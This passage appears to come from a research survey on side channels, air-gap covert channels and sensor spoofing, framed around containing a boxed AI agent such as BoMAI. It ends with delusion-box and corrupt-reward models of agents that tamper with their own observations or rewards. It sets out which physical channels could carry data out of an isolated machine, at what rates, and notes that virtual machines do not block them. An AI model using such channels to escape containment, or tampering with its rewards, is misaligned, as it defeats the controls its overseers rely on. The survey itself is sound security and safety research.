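Van Eck also estimated that a television could pick up a screen's image from about one kilometre away. He got that figure by adding up the likely benefits of a better antenna, stronger frequencies and helpful reflections, so it is weaker evidence than the 50 metres. In a later demonstration for the BBC in London, his team picked up screens inside buildings from a van with a ten-metre mast. Several people in the Netherlands had complained that their televisions were showing information from a nearby travel agency, which suggests that reception could happen without special equipment.

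None of the displays van Eck tested exceeded the proposed international limits on interference. Those limits were meant to protect radio and television reception, and a signal too weak to disrupt a broadcast can still carry readable text. Parts of a machine unrelated to the display can also radiate its signal, and van Eck gave the main power cable as an example.

### Sound from a laptop

Some computers emit a faint whine as they work. It comes from components in the power supply, such as capacitors and coils, that vibrate as the processor draws more or less current. A processor carries out billions of instructions a second, but an ordinary microphone detects nothing above about 20,000 vibrations a second, so it cannot distinguish individual instructions.

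In *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis*, Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2014) sent specially chosen encrypted messages to a laptop running GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. If the next bit of the secret key was 1, a calculation inside the program was full of zeros, and if it was 0, the same calculation was full of random-looking numbers. GnuPG skipped some work on zeros, so the value of the bit affected the sound the laptop made. In one case they analysed, decrypting a single message repeated the effect 129,024 times, which made the difference in sound last several tenths of a second.

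With a sensitive microphone, they recovered a 4096-bit RSA key in about an hour. They had to extract only 1,024 bits from the sound, at about 3.5 seconds each, because a mathematical shortcut gives the rest. For some laptops, a mobile phone worked as the microphone from 30 centimetres away. A microphone in a parabolic reflector worked from four metres with automatic signal processing, and from ten metres when a person helped with the processing.

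Microphones can also pick up radio interference, so the researchers tested whether the signal was sound by putting cork or thick cloth in front of theirs. This blocked most of the signal, which confirmed that it was sound. A metal mesh made to stop radio waves had almost no effect. Genkin and colleagues later obtained a similar signal from the electric potential of a computer's metal case, which they measured by touching the case with a bare hand or through the ground wire at the far end of a network cable.

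The observer still has to get the chosen messages decrypted. One e-mail plug-in decrypted messages automatically when they arrived if the user's password was already stored. The attack therefore used a modelled channel, incoming e-mail, to strengthen an unmodelled one. Signal strength varied greatly between machines, and older computers tended to be louder.

Earlier defences had not anticipated this attack. A US National Security Agency document from 1982 defined acoustic leaks as coming from mechanical or electromechanical devices, which excludes a humming capacitor. GnuPG's developers had recently protected it against a different side channel by making it do the extra multiplication at every step, a repair Kocher had warned about. According to Genkin and colleagues, this made their attack easier because it doubled the number of multiplications and made the pattern more regular. The sound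 from one of these laptops was most informative at about 35,000 hertz. The vibration barrier in BoMAI's box was designed with only the operator in mind and might not block sound at that frequency.

### Hertzbleed

Programmers defend against timing attacks with *constant-time* code, which never branches on a secret and uses only instructions that take the same number of clock cycles regardless of the data. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) found that this isn't enough on modern Intel and AMD processors, because the length of a clock cycle can also depend on the data.

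A busy processor lowers its clock frequency to stay within limits on power and temperature. It draws more power when the data it processes has more 1s or more bits changing. In one test, a processor repeating the same instruction alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 billion cycles a second, and it spent more time at the lower speed when the number it was working on had more 1s. Because the data affects the clock frequency, it also affects the running time, which somebody can measure without access to the power supply.

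The researchers used this to attack two constant-time implementations of SIKE, a method for agreeing on a shared key. They constructed messages that left the calculation stuck on zeros if one bit of the secret key differed from the bit before it. Processing zeros takes less power, so the processor ran faster. To attack Cloudflare's library, they sent 300 requests at once. The last reply came back within 660.2 milliseconds if the calculation got stuck and took at least 662.5 milliseconds if it didn't. They repeated the measurement 400 times for each bit to distinguish such similar times reliably.

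This recovered 364 of the key's 378 bits, and the attacker found the other 14 by trying every possibility. The whole attack took 36 hours and at least 43 million requests, sent 300 at a time. The same attack on Microsoft's library took 89 hours. Attacker and server were on the same network, with an average round trip of about 0.7 milliseconds. A longer route with more variable delays would add noise, so the attack would need more requests.

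The repair suggested earlier for noninterference proofs was to count the delay as part of the reply. Hertzbleed shows that the modeller must also decide how to measure that delay. A proof about constant-time code applies to the number of clock cycles, but somebody across the network measures the delay in seconds. The key can therefore leak through the conversion from cycles to seconds even when the proof and the code are both correct.

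In a 2022 mailing-list discussion titled *HertzBleed*, Patrick Longa noted that attacks using zeros were already known to work for observers who could measure power. The new and alarming part was that remote observers could get the same information from the running time. An engineer who had dismissed power analysis because nobody could physically reach the machine would have wrongly assumed that the power and timing channels were separate.

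Cloudflare and Microsoft fixed their libraries by rejecting the special messages, which slowed decryption by 5% and 11% respectively but left the underlying channel in place. *Hertzbleed Attack*, the researchers' website, describes frequency scaling as a processor feature rather than a bug, and reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned to change it with a microcode update. Switching off the processor's boost mode stopped the leak in the researchers' experiments, but it slows the machine considerably and may not work on every system. Mathematicians have since broken SIKE by unrelated means, but follow-up work in 2023 extended Hertzbleed to other cryptographic methods and to graphics processors.

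### Neural-network hardware

The same methods can in principle recover a neural network's *weights*, the numbers set during training. A network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. An observer who knows the inputs can guess a weight, predict the running total and compare the prediction with a trace. Graphics processors make this harder by doing many multiplications at once, so each one contributes only a little to the signal.

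*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an experiment called BarraCUDA on a Jetson Nano, a small computer with an Nvidia graphics processor. The researchers placed an electromagnetic probe close to the processor and recorded about 15 million traces over ten days. They recovered weights of a neural network, but they already knew its structure and chose its inputs.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, did better on a newer Jetson by modelling how the processor groups its work. The processor runs 32 threads together and several of them use the same weight, so the researchers added up the predicted leakage from all the calculations that shared it. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, using an average of somewhere between 100,000 and 300,000 traces (the paper gives both figures), compared with millions for BarraCUDA. Each weight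 had only 256 possible values, and the researchers set most of the inputs to zero to attack one weight at a time.

They also pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, while it ran a language model with about a billion weights. They detected leakage from up to a metre away, even through glass. In one test, 300,000 traces were enough to distinguish runs in which a particular weight stayed fixed from runs in which it varied. Finding the weight's value is much harder. They estimate that recovering each weight could require testing up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) possibilities, and the method needs more control over the inputs than a language model normally allows.

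Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, give reasons to doubt that such attacks will soon recover whole networks. They simulated an ideal observer who knows the network's structure and sees the Hamming weight or distance at every step without noise. This observer can recover a key for AES, the current standard cipher, from fewer than ten traces. But for an image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights, 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly.

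Rounding is one reason two different weights can produce identical leakage. In the 16-bit format studied, numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart, so if the running total is 9, adding either 0.001 or 0.002 leaves it at 9. The inverse-square law doesn't apply here because it describes how averaging removes noise, and there is no noise to remove. More traces help only if some of them contain inputs for which the two weights give different totals. This is less likely in deep layers because their inputs vary less.

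An attacker may not need exact weights. Qaiss and colleagues used 5,000 noise-free traces to produce a copy of the eight-layer network that was about as accurate as the original. An 11-layer network took 20,000 traces, and even 200,000 weren't enough for a 21-layer one. Recovering only the early layers still helped, because the attacker then needed less data to train the rest.

With a realistic amount of noise, Qaiss and colleagues needed more than 10 million traces to recover the first layer alone. *Kraken*, which shares three authors with their paper, reports much smaller numbers, probably because the set-ups differed. Qaiss and colleagues took their noise level from BarraCUDA and used 16-bit weights, while *Kraken* had a better leakage model, 8-bit weights and inputs chosen to isolate those weights. The number of traces needed to steal a layer therefore depends heavily on how well the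 attacker understands the hardware, and it could fall further without better antennas.

Results from one network may not carry over to another. Some earlier experiments used networks with random weights, which behave quite differently from trained ones. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) mentions an attack on a highly parallel accelerator that recovered weights only from filters with a single input and output channel. According to Qaiss and colleagues, nobody has yet published an attack that recovers every layer of a realistic trained network from physical measurements on such a device.

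### Known targets and nearby observers

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers owned the target, knew what software it was running and could repeat the same operation as often as they liked. They also worked close to the target, except in van Eck's experiments on screens and the Hertzbleed attack on a server. The results therefore show that the information leaves the machine, but not how often an attacker without these advantages could collect it. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* (2006) found few published cases in which an attacker had gained anything practical from such emissions, though spies who succeed have little reason to publish.

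Knowledge of the target matters because these methods work by testing guesses. A key has a fixed length, and the observer can predict how each possible piece of it would affect the trace. An observer trying to learn what an AI agent was planning would have no comparable list of guesses, but might still learn something coarser. Before Genkin and colleagues knew how to extract a key, they could tell from a laptop's sound which kind of instruction it was running and which of several keys it was using. A program that was deliberately signalling would be easier to observe, because it could use the operations that were easiest to detect.

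A failed attack is weak evidence that a machine is safe. Kocher and colleagues reported that several vulnerable products had passed security reviews because the reviewers had analysed their measurements naively. A better statistical method would have found the leak in the same data. This makes it hard to set the limit λ that leakage-resilient ciphers depend on. Recovering ten bits proves that λ must be at least ten, but recovering nothing may only mean that the observer used the wrong leakage function f.

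## Experiments on signalling out of computers with no network

Researchers have also tested how much data a program could deliberately send out of an *air-gapped* computer, one with no connection to any outside network. Armed forces, financial firms and operators of critical infrastructure use air gaps to protect their most sensitive machines.

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers install their own software on the isolated computer. The software varies some physical quantity, such as the power the processor draws, and a nearby receiver records the variation and recovers the bits. The researchers then measure how far the signal carries, how many bits arrive each second and how many are wrong. The studies cover only the last stage of an attack. They assume that an attacker has already got the software onto the machine, which is plausible because malware has reached isolated networks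 before.

### Carriers, distances and rates

*ODINI* (2018) sorts the carriers into five kinds: electromagnetic, magnetic, acoustic, thermal and optical. In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) added electric current. Their program sent data by varying a computer's workload, and they read the data from the mains supply.

Radio generally has the longest range. In *TEMPEST-LoRa*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) made an ordinary video cable transmit to a gateway for LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio system used by many sensors. The gateway was an unmodified commercial product, so an attacker might be able to use someone else's gateway nearby. *RAMBO* (2024) describes using computer memory as a radio transmitter to send a picture of the toy robot Optimus Prime.

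Some secure sites remove speakers to prevent leaks through sound. *PIXHELL* (Guri, 2025) produced sound without a speaker by displaying images that made components inside an LCD screen vibrate. The paper also proposes using the effect openly, for example to pair devices, which would make it a modelled channel. *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) used ordinary speakers to send signals to a smartwatch at pitches too high for people to hear.

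Other studies used a hard drive's indicator light (*LED-it-GO*, 2017) and the heat that passes between neighbouring computers (Guri, *BitWhisper*, 2015). *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) signalled by changing the power state of USB devices. The receiver was a phone charging from the computer, or someone watching the light on a mouse. Software that inspected every USB data transfer would not find the message, because none of the transfers contains it.

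| Study | Carrier | Receiver | Greatest distance | Rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Radio from a video cable | LoRa gateway | 87.5 m | Up to 21,600 bits/s | 7% of messages lost at 20 m |
| MAGNETO | Processor's magnetic field | Phone's magnetic sensor | – | Up to 5 bits/s | – |
| Guri, *SmartAttack* | Ultrasound | Smartwatch | 9 m | 5–50 bits/s | 0% at 5 bits/s from a laptop |
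| Guri, *PIXHELL* | Sound from a screen | Phone | 2.5 m | 5–20 bits/s | – |
| *LED-it-GO* | Hard-drive light | Observer in view of the light | – | Up to 4,000 bits/s | – |
| Guri, *BitWhisper* | Heat | Temperature sensors in the next computer | 0.4 m | 1–8 bits an hour | – |
| Guri and colleagues, *PowerHammer* | Mains current | Sensor on the computer's own power line | – | 1,000 bits/s | 0% |
| The same | Mains current | Sensor at the building's electrical panel | – | 10 bits/s | 4.2% |
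| Choi and colleagues | USB power state | Charging phone, or a person watching | – | 0.2–1 bit/s | – |

Dashes mark missing figures, and the MAGNETO rate comes from a comparison of earlier work by Choi and colleagues.

The figures in a table row do not always come from the same test. Sun and colleagues reached 21,600 bits a second at 10 metres, and used a slower setting to reach 87.5 metres. They define the greatest distance as the farthest point at which at least one correct copy of a repeated message arrived. A message can therefore be received at 87.5 metres, but the figure does not show how often this succeeds. At 20 metres, the slower setting delivered 93% of short messages.

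For signals sent through mains current, noise limits the rate more than distance does. The rate falls from 1,000 bits a second to 10 at the electrical panel because lights, televisions and other computers share the line. The rate also depends on the sending machine. A server sent 333 bits a second with 4.8% errors, while a Raspberry Pi, a small low-power computer, sent only 10 with the same error rate.

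Sending bits faster can also convey less information. When Guri and colleagues raised the server's rate from 333 to 500 bits a second, its error rate rose from 4.8% to 26%. By Shannon's formula for a channel that flips bits, the capacity fell from about 240 bits a second to about 87. A bit rate reported without an error rate is therefore a poor measure of how much information a channel can carry.

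Running the program in a virtual machine, a common way to isolate an AI agent, did not stop these signals. Mains signals sent from a virtual machine were about as strong as those sent without one at low frequencies, and weaker at high frequencies. In *BitWhisper*, a program warmed the neighbouring computer by 3°C from inside a virtual machine, compared with 4°C without one.

### What a given rate permits

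How much a slow channel matters depends on what the sender needs to transmit. The times below are for sending a 256-bit key and a terabyte, assuming no errors or pauses. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, roughly the size of a neural network with a trillion 8-bit weights.

| Rate | Example | 256-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits an hour | Heat between computers | 32 hours | 114 million years |
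| 1 bit/s | USB power state | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 250,000 years |
| 10 bits/s | Mains current at the panel | 26 seconds | 25,000 years |
| 1,000 bits/s | Mains current at the computer | 0.26 seconds | 250 years |
| 21,600 bits/s | Radio from a video cable | 0.01 seconds | 12 years |

All of these channels are too slow to be practical for copying a terabyte, but every one except heat can send a key in under half an hour. At 0.2 bits a second, the slowest USB rate, a key takes about 21 minutes. Limiting the speed of a leak can therefore protect a large body of data much more easily than it can protect a key.

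This protection is weaker if the key unlocks the data, because someone who already has an encrypted copy of the terabyte needs only the 256 bits. It is also weaker if the sender can pick out what matters and send only that. A 1,000-word summary is about 48,000 bits without compression, which takes 80 minutes to send at 10 bits a second.

*BeatCoin* (2018), a study of how attackers might steal cryptocurrency wallet keys, considers heat less relevant because it carries data so slowly. That seems right if the thief has only an afternoon, but a wallet's key may stay the same for years, so a key that takes 32 hours to send could still be useful. The harder part would be keeping two infected computers side by side, with their signals undisturbed, for that long.

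### Heat as an output and an input

Most air-gap studies only send information out of the isolated computer, but *BitWhisper* also uses heat to send information in. When one computer runs a heavy workload, it warms the computer beside it, and the second computer's built-in temperature sensors register the change. Either computer can send or receive, but only one can send at a time. In a demonstration, one computer used heat to send the other commands to aim and fire a toy rocket launcher.

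The channel depends heavily on how the computers are placed. When they were almost touching, the receiver warmed by one degree after three minutes and by four degrees after 26. At 30 to 35 centimetres it warmed by at most one degree, the smallest change its sensors could report, and beyond 40 centimetres it detected nothing. Moving the pair to the middle of a room, away from walls and furniture, increased the time it took to warm by one degree to about 25 minutes. When one computer was on top of the other, the upper one warmed the lower by a degree in five minutes, but the lower one took 12 minutes to do the same to the upper.

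A designer who listed the isolated computer's observations might well include its temperature. The designer would be wrong to assume that a rise in temperature always originates in the computer itself, for example from a heavy workload or a failed fan. Here the reading is accurate, but somebody outside has caused the machine to warm up. This differs from sensor tampering, in which the reading changes without a corresponding change in the thing measured.

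Heat could also provide the kind of return path that would undermine the safety theorem for BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room. The agent's calculations would warm the machine outside, and that machine could then warm the agent's computer. At eight bits an hour, one bit each way takes 15 minutes, so an hour-long episode would allow about four exchanges.

Receiving signals through heat is easier to prevent than sending them. A correctly executed program can learn about the heat only if it receives a temperature reading or something that depends on temperature, such as its own running time. An operator could withhold both from the program, but the computer would still warm its neighbour.

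Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025), in *Talking to the Airgap*, found an inward channel that uses radio signals but needs no dedicated radio receiver, microphone or temperature sensor. They tested 14 devices built around microcontrollers (small computers on a single chip), and all 14 responded to radio signals. A microcontroller usually includes a circuit that converts voltages into numbers, and the wiring on the circuit board can act as an antenna for it. Eight of the devices were cryptocurrency wallets, some advertised as air-gapped, and another was a small drone.

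One circuit board received 1,000 bits a second from 20 metres away with 6.2% errors, and made no errors at 3 metres. The researchers used a 20-watt transmitter, removed the devices from their cases and had full control of the software. To check whether the USB cable was acting as the antenna, they disconnected it and ran the board on a battery. One of three reception paths disappeared, one stayed the same and one became more sensitive, so a device's unmodelled inputs can depend on what is plugged into it.

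### A pin specified as an input

A list of channels can include the right component but give the wrong direction for it. In *Analog Pin Directionality as an Exfiltration Attack Surface in Mixed-Signal ICs* (Ranganatham, Adiga and colleagues, 2026), data leaves a chip through a pin that its designers specified only as an input.

The chip measures a person's pulse using light. A light sensor connects to one of its pins, and an amplifier inside the chip reads the signal and also helps set the voltage on that pin. The researchers built a version of the chip with a tiny malicious circuit that slightly disturbs the amplifier according to the data it is sending. Someone who touches a probe to the pin can then recover the data.

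The researchers sent a 256-bit test message at 6 bits a second, which takes about 43 seconds, and it arrived without errors. They also report rates of up to 10,000 bits a second, but the evidence is weaker because those tests used simple alternating patterns and the researchers estimated the error rate from signal strength instead of counting errors in a message. The estimates ranged from almost zero to 32% across all their conditions.

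Ordinary tests would probably miss the channel because they check whether the chip measures a pulse correctly, and it does. The malicious circuit shifted the voltage on the pin by at most 5.9% of the pulse signal, while normal differences in manufacturing and temperature shifted it by up to 34.3%. Ranganatham and colleagues consider the channel detectable. A test that looked for outgoing signals on input pins could find it, but standard tests do not check a pin's direction.

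In Hutter's model, the agent reads the perception tape without changing it. On the chip, the circuit that reads the signal also affects it, so the perception channel can also carry information out. Listing every pin would not have revealed this problem, because the pin was already listed as an input.

The experiment shows that calling a pin an input does not rule out its use as an output. It does not show that ordinary input pins leak secrets, because someone has to add the circuit when the chip is designed or manufactured, supply it with the secret and then get physical access to the pin.

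### Conditions and sample sizes

These studies establish that the channels exist, but an attacker would also have to infect the isolated computer and get a receiver close enough. *SmartAttack* requires infecting the watch as well. People may notice the signals, so an attacker might have to wait until nobody is at the computer. The images that make a screen emit sound are visible unless the attacker dims them, which weakens the signal. Changing the power state of USB devices can trigger notifications or make a mouse stop working.

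Noise affects some channels more than others. Typing on a keyboard barely affected the ultrasound in *SmartAttack*, because most key noise is at lower pitches. The direction of the watch mattered more, since the wearer's body could block the signal. Heavy calculations on the sending computer greatly increased the errors in the mains-current signal, while watching a video or typing a document weakened it only moderately.

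These experiments often use small samples. Apart from 0% and 100%, every error rate in *SmartAttack* is close to a multiple of 1/24, such as 4.16%, 8.33% or 12.5%, which suggests that each figure comes from a single 24-bit message. If so, a result of 0% is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. Such a small sample would also help to explain why the laptop's signal at 50 bits a second failed completely at 8 metres but arrived without errors at 9.

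*PowerHammer* used more data, but still not much. At the electrical panel, it sent 200 random bits three times at each speed. Even with no errors in 600 bits, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.5%. At that rate, a 256-bit key would arrive intact only about 28% of the time, although a sender could fix this with some redundancy.

*Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026), a review of research on side channels inside processors, counts missing sample sizes and error rates as weaknesses in an evaluation, and recommends stating the exact hardware and how the sender and receiver synchronise. The same standards make sense for air-gap studies. Choi and colleagues meet some of them. They say that they did not measure error rates systematically, and they report their failures. They could signal through a mouse, a webcam or a USB hub with a Windows laptop, but none of the five accessories they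 tried with an Ubuntu desktop worked.

### Results from other laboratories

Six of the eight studies in the table of channels come from Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. A single group is likely to reuse its methods and assumptions, so a study from another laboratory adds more evidence than a further study from this group.

The independent evidence is strongest for radio. Markus Kuhn and Ross Anderson showed in 1998 that software could control the radio emissions from a display. An open-source program later used the same effect to play a Beethoven tune on a nearby radio. Guri's group then sent data from video cables to phones up to 22 metres away, and Sun and colleagues extended the range with LoRa. Different groups have also obtained signals from computer memory. Guri's group reached 1,000 bits a second within 5.5 metres. BitJabber reached 100,000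 to 300,000 bits a second within 3 metres, and EMLoRa reached speeds of up to 14 bits a second and distances of up to 137 metres.

Independent experiments also support the sound and electric current channels. In 2013, Michael Hanspach used inaudible sound to send 20 bits a second between laptops 19 metres apart, a greater distance than in *SmartAttack*. Guri's group and Choi's group have each sent data through the small speaker on a computer's motherboard. Riccardo Spolaor and colleagues recovered data from a phone by measuring the power it drew from a charger, at 1.25 bits a second in 2017 and up to 10 in 2025. None of these experiments exactly repeats another, so they support the existence of the channels better than they support any particular distance or rate.

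There is less evidence for signalling by heat. Staat et al. and Choi et al. each compare earlier air-gap channels, and *BitWhisper* is the only study in either comparison that uses heat to send data between computers.

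## Sensor tampering in theory and experiment

Sensor tampering breaks the agent-environment loop's assumption that an observation tracks what it is supposed to measure. An outsider can tamper with a sensor by sending it a signal, and an agent might tamper with its own sensors if that raised its reward. Engineers have studied attacks by outsiders mostly through experiments, while most of the work on tampering by agents is mathematical.

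### Light, sound and radio waves

A sensor converts a physical quantity into a voltage, and a circuit turns the voltage into a number. Other quantities can produce the same voltage. In a phone's microphone, for example, sound bends a thin membrane facing a fixed plate, and a small chip converts the movement into a voltage. Anything else that moves the membrane or creates a current in the chip can produce the same number, so software that receives only the number can't determine what caused it.

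In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) aimed a laser at the opening of a microphone and varied the beam's brightness in the pattern of a recorded voice command. The microphone responded as if someone had spoken. To find out why, they opened a microphone and lit its parts separately. Less than 0.1 milliwatts of light on the chip was enough to overload the microphone. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy stopped this, but light on the membrane still produced a signal, probably by making it vibrate. The chip and the membrane were therefore two separate unmodelled inputs.

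The researchers tested 17 phones, smart speakers and other voice-controlled devices. They counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised each of four commands, including one to open a garage door, three times in a row. They dropped one command for Facebook's assistant because it never recognised the word "laser". At 30 centimetres, the attack succeeded on every device, using between 0.5 and 60 milliwatts of laser power. With a telephoto lens and 5 milliwatts, the US limit for a laser pointer, it succeeded on two smart speakers from 110 metres, the length of the longest corridor available. Phones were harder to attack, and the three models tested had a maximum range of only 5 to 10 metres even at 60 milliwatts.

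Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, but an attacker can try again if an attempt fails. The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone, though the beam can pass through a closed window.

Sound can similarly affect an accelerometer, which measures acceleration by the movement of a tiny weight on springs. Sound at the right frequency makes the weight vibrate. The vibration is equal in both directions, so it should average out to zero, and most accelerometers also filter out fast vibrations. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) found two flaws that can turn the vibration into a steady false reading.

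One flaw is that the amplifier cannot produce a voltage above a certain limit. If it cuts off more of the wave on one side than on the other, the wave's average is no longer zero. The filter then removes the vibration but leaves the average, which looks like constant acceleration.

The other flaw is a filter that lets some of the vibration through to the circuit that takes the readings. Suppose this circuit takes 150 readings a second and the sound has a frequency of 3,300 hertz. The weight swings back and forth exactly 22 times between readings, so they all catch it at the same point and have the same value even though the weight is moving.

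Trippel and colleagues put a loudspeaker 10 centimetres above 20 models of accelerometer from five manufacturers. Of these models, 13 had the amplifier flaw, 15 had the filter flaw, and three had neither. By varying the sound, the researchers made motionless sensors produce readings that spelled "WALNUT" when plotted. They could control sensors with the amplifier flaw indefinitely, but they could control digital sensors with the filter flaw for only a second or two, because the time between readings was slightly irregular.

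They also attacked finished products, using a $5 speaker to add 3,000 false steps an hour to a Fitbit activity tracker. In another test, a phone played a music file that changed the readings of its own accelerometer, which an app was using to steer a toy car. However, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Injected and Delivered*, noted that few attacks of this kind had effectively controlled sensors inside real systems, partly because the earlier work had not allowed for drifting sampling rates.

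Radio waves can bypass the part of a sensor that measures. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) used the wire between a microphone and its amplifier as an antenna. With less than 100 milliwatts, they sent speech and music into webcams and a Bluetooth headset from up to one or two metres away. On a standard scale of speech clarity from 0 to 1, the radio signal averaged 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 for sound from a loudspeaker. They also phoned a bank's automated service and entered a credit card number by injecting telephone keypad tones.

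The same researchers tested a pacemaker and three implantable defibrillators, which can also pace the heart. These devices send a pulse when they detect no heartbeat, so a false heartbeat can make them stop. In open air, a 10-watt amplifier stopped the pacing from median maximum distances of 0.68 to 1.57 metres, depending on the device. It also made one defibrillator deliver a shock from 1.67 metres. The human body weakens radio signals, so the researchers repeated the tests in salt water. With the whole device submerged, they could not stop the pacing. With only the tips of the wires submerged, they could stop it from 3 to 5 centimetres. In a synthetic human body, where they ran only two trials, the limit was 8 centimetres. Anyone relying on the open-air figures alone would have greatly overestimated the danger to patients.

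*GhostTac* (2026) tested radio interference on 15 commercial touch sensors from eight manufacturers. Five were from robot hands, which use touch to judge, for example, whether an object is slipping. The interference produced both steady and changing false readings on every sensor with several sensing units. A 1,325-megahertz signal stopped one sensor from working altogether.

According to *SenTrojan* (2026), attacks from outside often work only on particular sensors, and their effects are hard to sustain once the signal stops. As a way around these limits, the paper studies a malicious circuit that is hidden inside the sensor and responds to a chosen physical signal. This attack, like the altered pulse sensor that sent data out through an input pin, requires access to the hardware before the victim receives it.

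### A formal model of sensor attacks

Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *SoK: A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, describe all these attacks with one set of equations. They treat a sensor as a chain of m components, such as a membrane, an amplifier, a filter and a digitiser. Component i receives a legitimate signal xᵢ and some noise nᵢ, and its output is the next component's input:

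xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ)

Combining all the components gives the final reading, y = f(x₁, n), where n is the list of noises. An attacker adds something to the noise:

y = f(x₁, n + a′), where a′ᵢ = hᵢ(aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the physical signal that the attacker directs at component i, and hᵢ describes what that signal becomes inside the sensor. In the laser attack, a is the beam and h includes the conversion of light into current in the microphone's chip. The sound in the room, x₁, stays the same. Yan and colleagues exclude attacks that change the thing measured, such as heating a thermometer with a hairdryer. This rule would also exclude the messages that one computer sent another through heat.

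An attack begins with an *injection* step, which gets a signal into the chain. It may also need *shaping* steps, which turn that signal into the reading the attacker wants. The radio attack on microphones shows why shaping matters. A voice signal m varies at up to a few thousand hertz, but a short wire picks up radio waves best at hundreds of millions of hertz. The attacker therefore transmits a fast wave whose strength follows the voice:

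v = (1 + m) cos(2πft)

An ideal amplifier would only make this wave larger, and the filter would then remove it. Real amplifiers also add a small amount of the square of their input, and

v² = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)² cos(4πft).

The filter removes the fast second term and leaves ½ + m + ½m², where ½ is a constant, m is the voice and ½m² is distortion. The amplifier has therefore recovered the voice from the radio wave, and the filter has removed the high-frequency signal that would have shown that the voice arrived by radio.

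This way of breaking down an attack is useful because attacks on different sensors share steps. For example, loud sound and strong light can both overload an amplifier. An attack also needs every step to work, so a designer can stop it by blocking any one of them. Trippel and colleagues suggest taking readings at random intervals, which would prevent the 3,300-hertz tone from looking constant.

As with Lampson's covert channels, the hard part is finding every hᵢ. A manufacturer's data sheet describes how a microphone responds to sound, but is much less likely to describe how it responds to a laser. An engineer can test a sensor over a range of frequencies, but the space of possible attack signals is infinite, as Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*. The model is therefore more useful for organising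 known channels than for finding unknown ones.

The equations also apply whether the signal comes from a stranger's loudspeaker or, as with the phone that played music to its own accelerometer, from the device itself.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what a highly capable agent would do if it could rewrite its own observations. They imagined a *delusion box* between the environment and the agent. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program dₜ for the box to run. If the environment sends eₜ, the agent receives

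oₜ = dₜ(eₜ).

At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that, for instance, always reports a perfect reward. Ring and Orseau considered four agents that are based on AIXI, the ideal learning agent, and differ in what they try to maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Rewards, which are part of its observations | Yes | It can set every reward to the maximum |
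| Goal seeker | Observations showing that it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Yes | It can produce those observations directly |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | It can make its observations easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | How much it learns about its environment | Not consistently | Its own program has little to teach it |

Suppose the reinforcement learner gives probability P to the existence of the box, and expects an average reward of r if the box exists but goes unused. Programming the box to report a reward of 1 is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), because the agent might get the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P is greater than 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

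The knowledge seeker avoids the box because false observations would stop it from learning about the rest of the world. Ring and Orseau call it the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed. It still wouldn't be a useful assistant, since its only goal is to learn. Strictly, the argument covers only a version that already knows its true environment, and Ring and Orseau present most of their results as arguments rather than rigorous proofs.

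Ring and Orseau next let the environment alter the code of an agent with a delusion box, so that the agent could lose its ability to use the box. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. This suggests that an agent with a delusion box might not be harmless, even though it could get everything it wanted without affecting anyone.

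An alternative is to define the agent's utility in terms of the world instead of its observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends that the agent score the state of the world according to its internal model. The agent would then gain nothing by rewriting its observations, provided it knew they were false, so it would have no reason to tamper with its own reward in this way, which is commonly called *wireheading*. This approach needs an accurate model, but the same piece argues that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hairdryer. The designers still have to give the agent the right utility function, which is difficult if the agent must learn it from rewards that may be wrong.

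### Corrupt rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied this learning problem. They started from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. They then separated the true reward from the reward the agent observes. A *corrupt-reward Markov decision process* has

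- a finite set S of states and a finite set A of actions;
- a rule T that gives the probability of each next state;
- a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1 for each state s;
- a corruption function C, so that in state s the agent observes C(s, R(s)).

One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always reports 1. C therefore turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor works properly. The model still assumes that the robot knows which state it is in, so the model covers false rewards but not false observations in general.

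Everitt and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, which is how much more true reward the agent could have collected if it had known the environment. Under their no-free-lunch theorem, if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

To see why, suppose the robot can go to any of four rooms and has visited them all. The rewards it observed, shown below, fit at least two different worlds.

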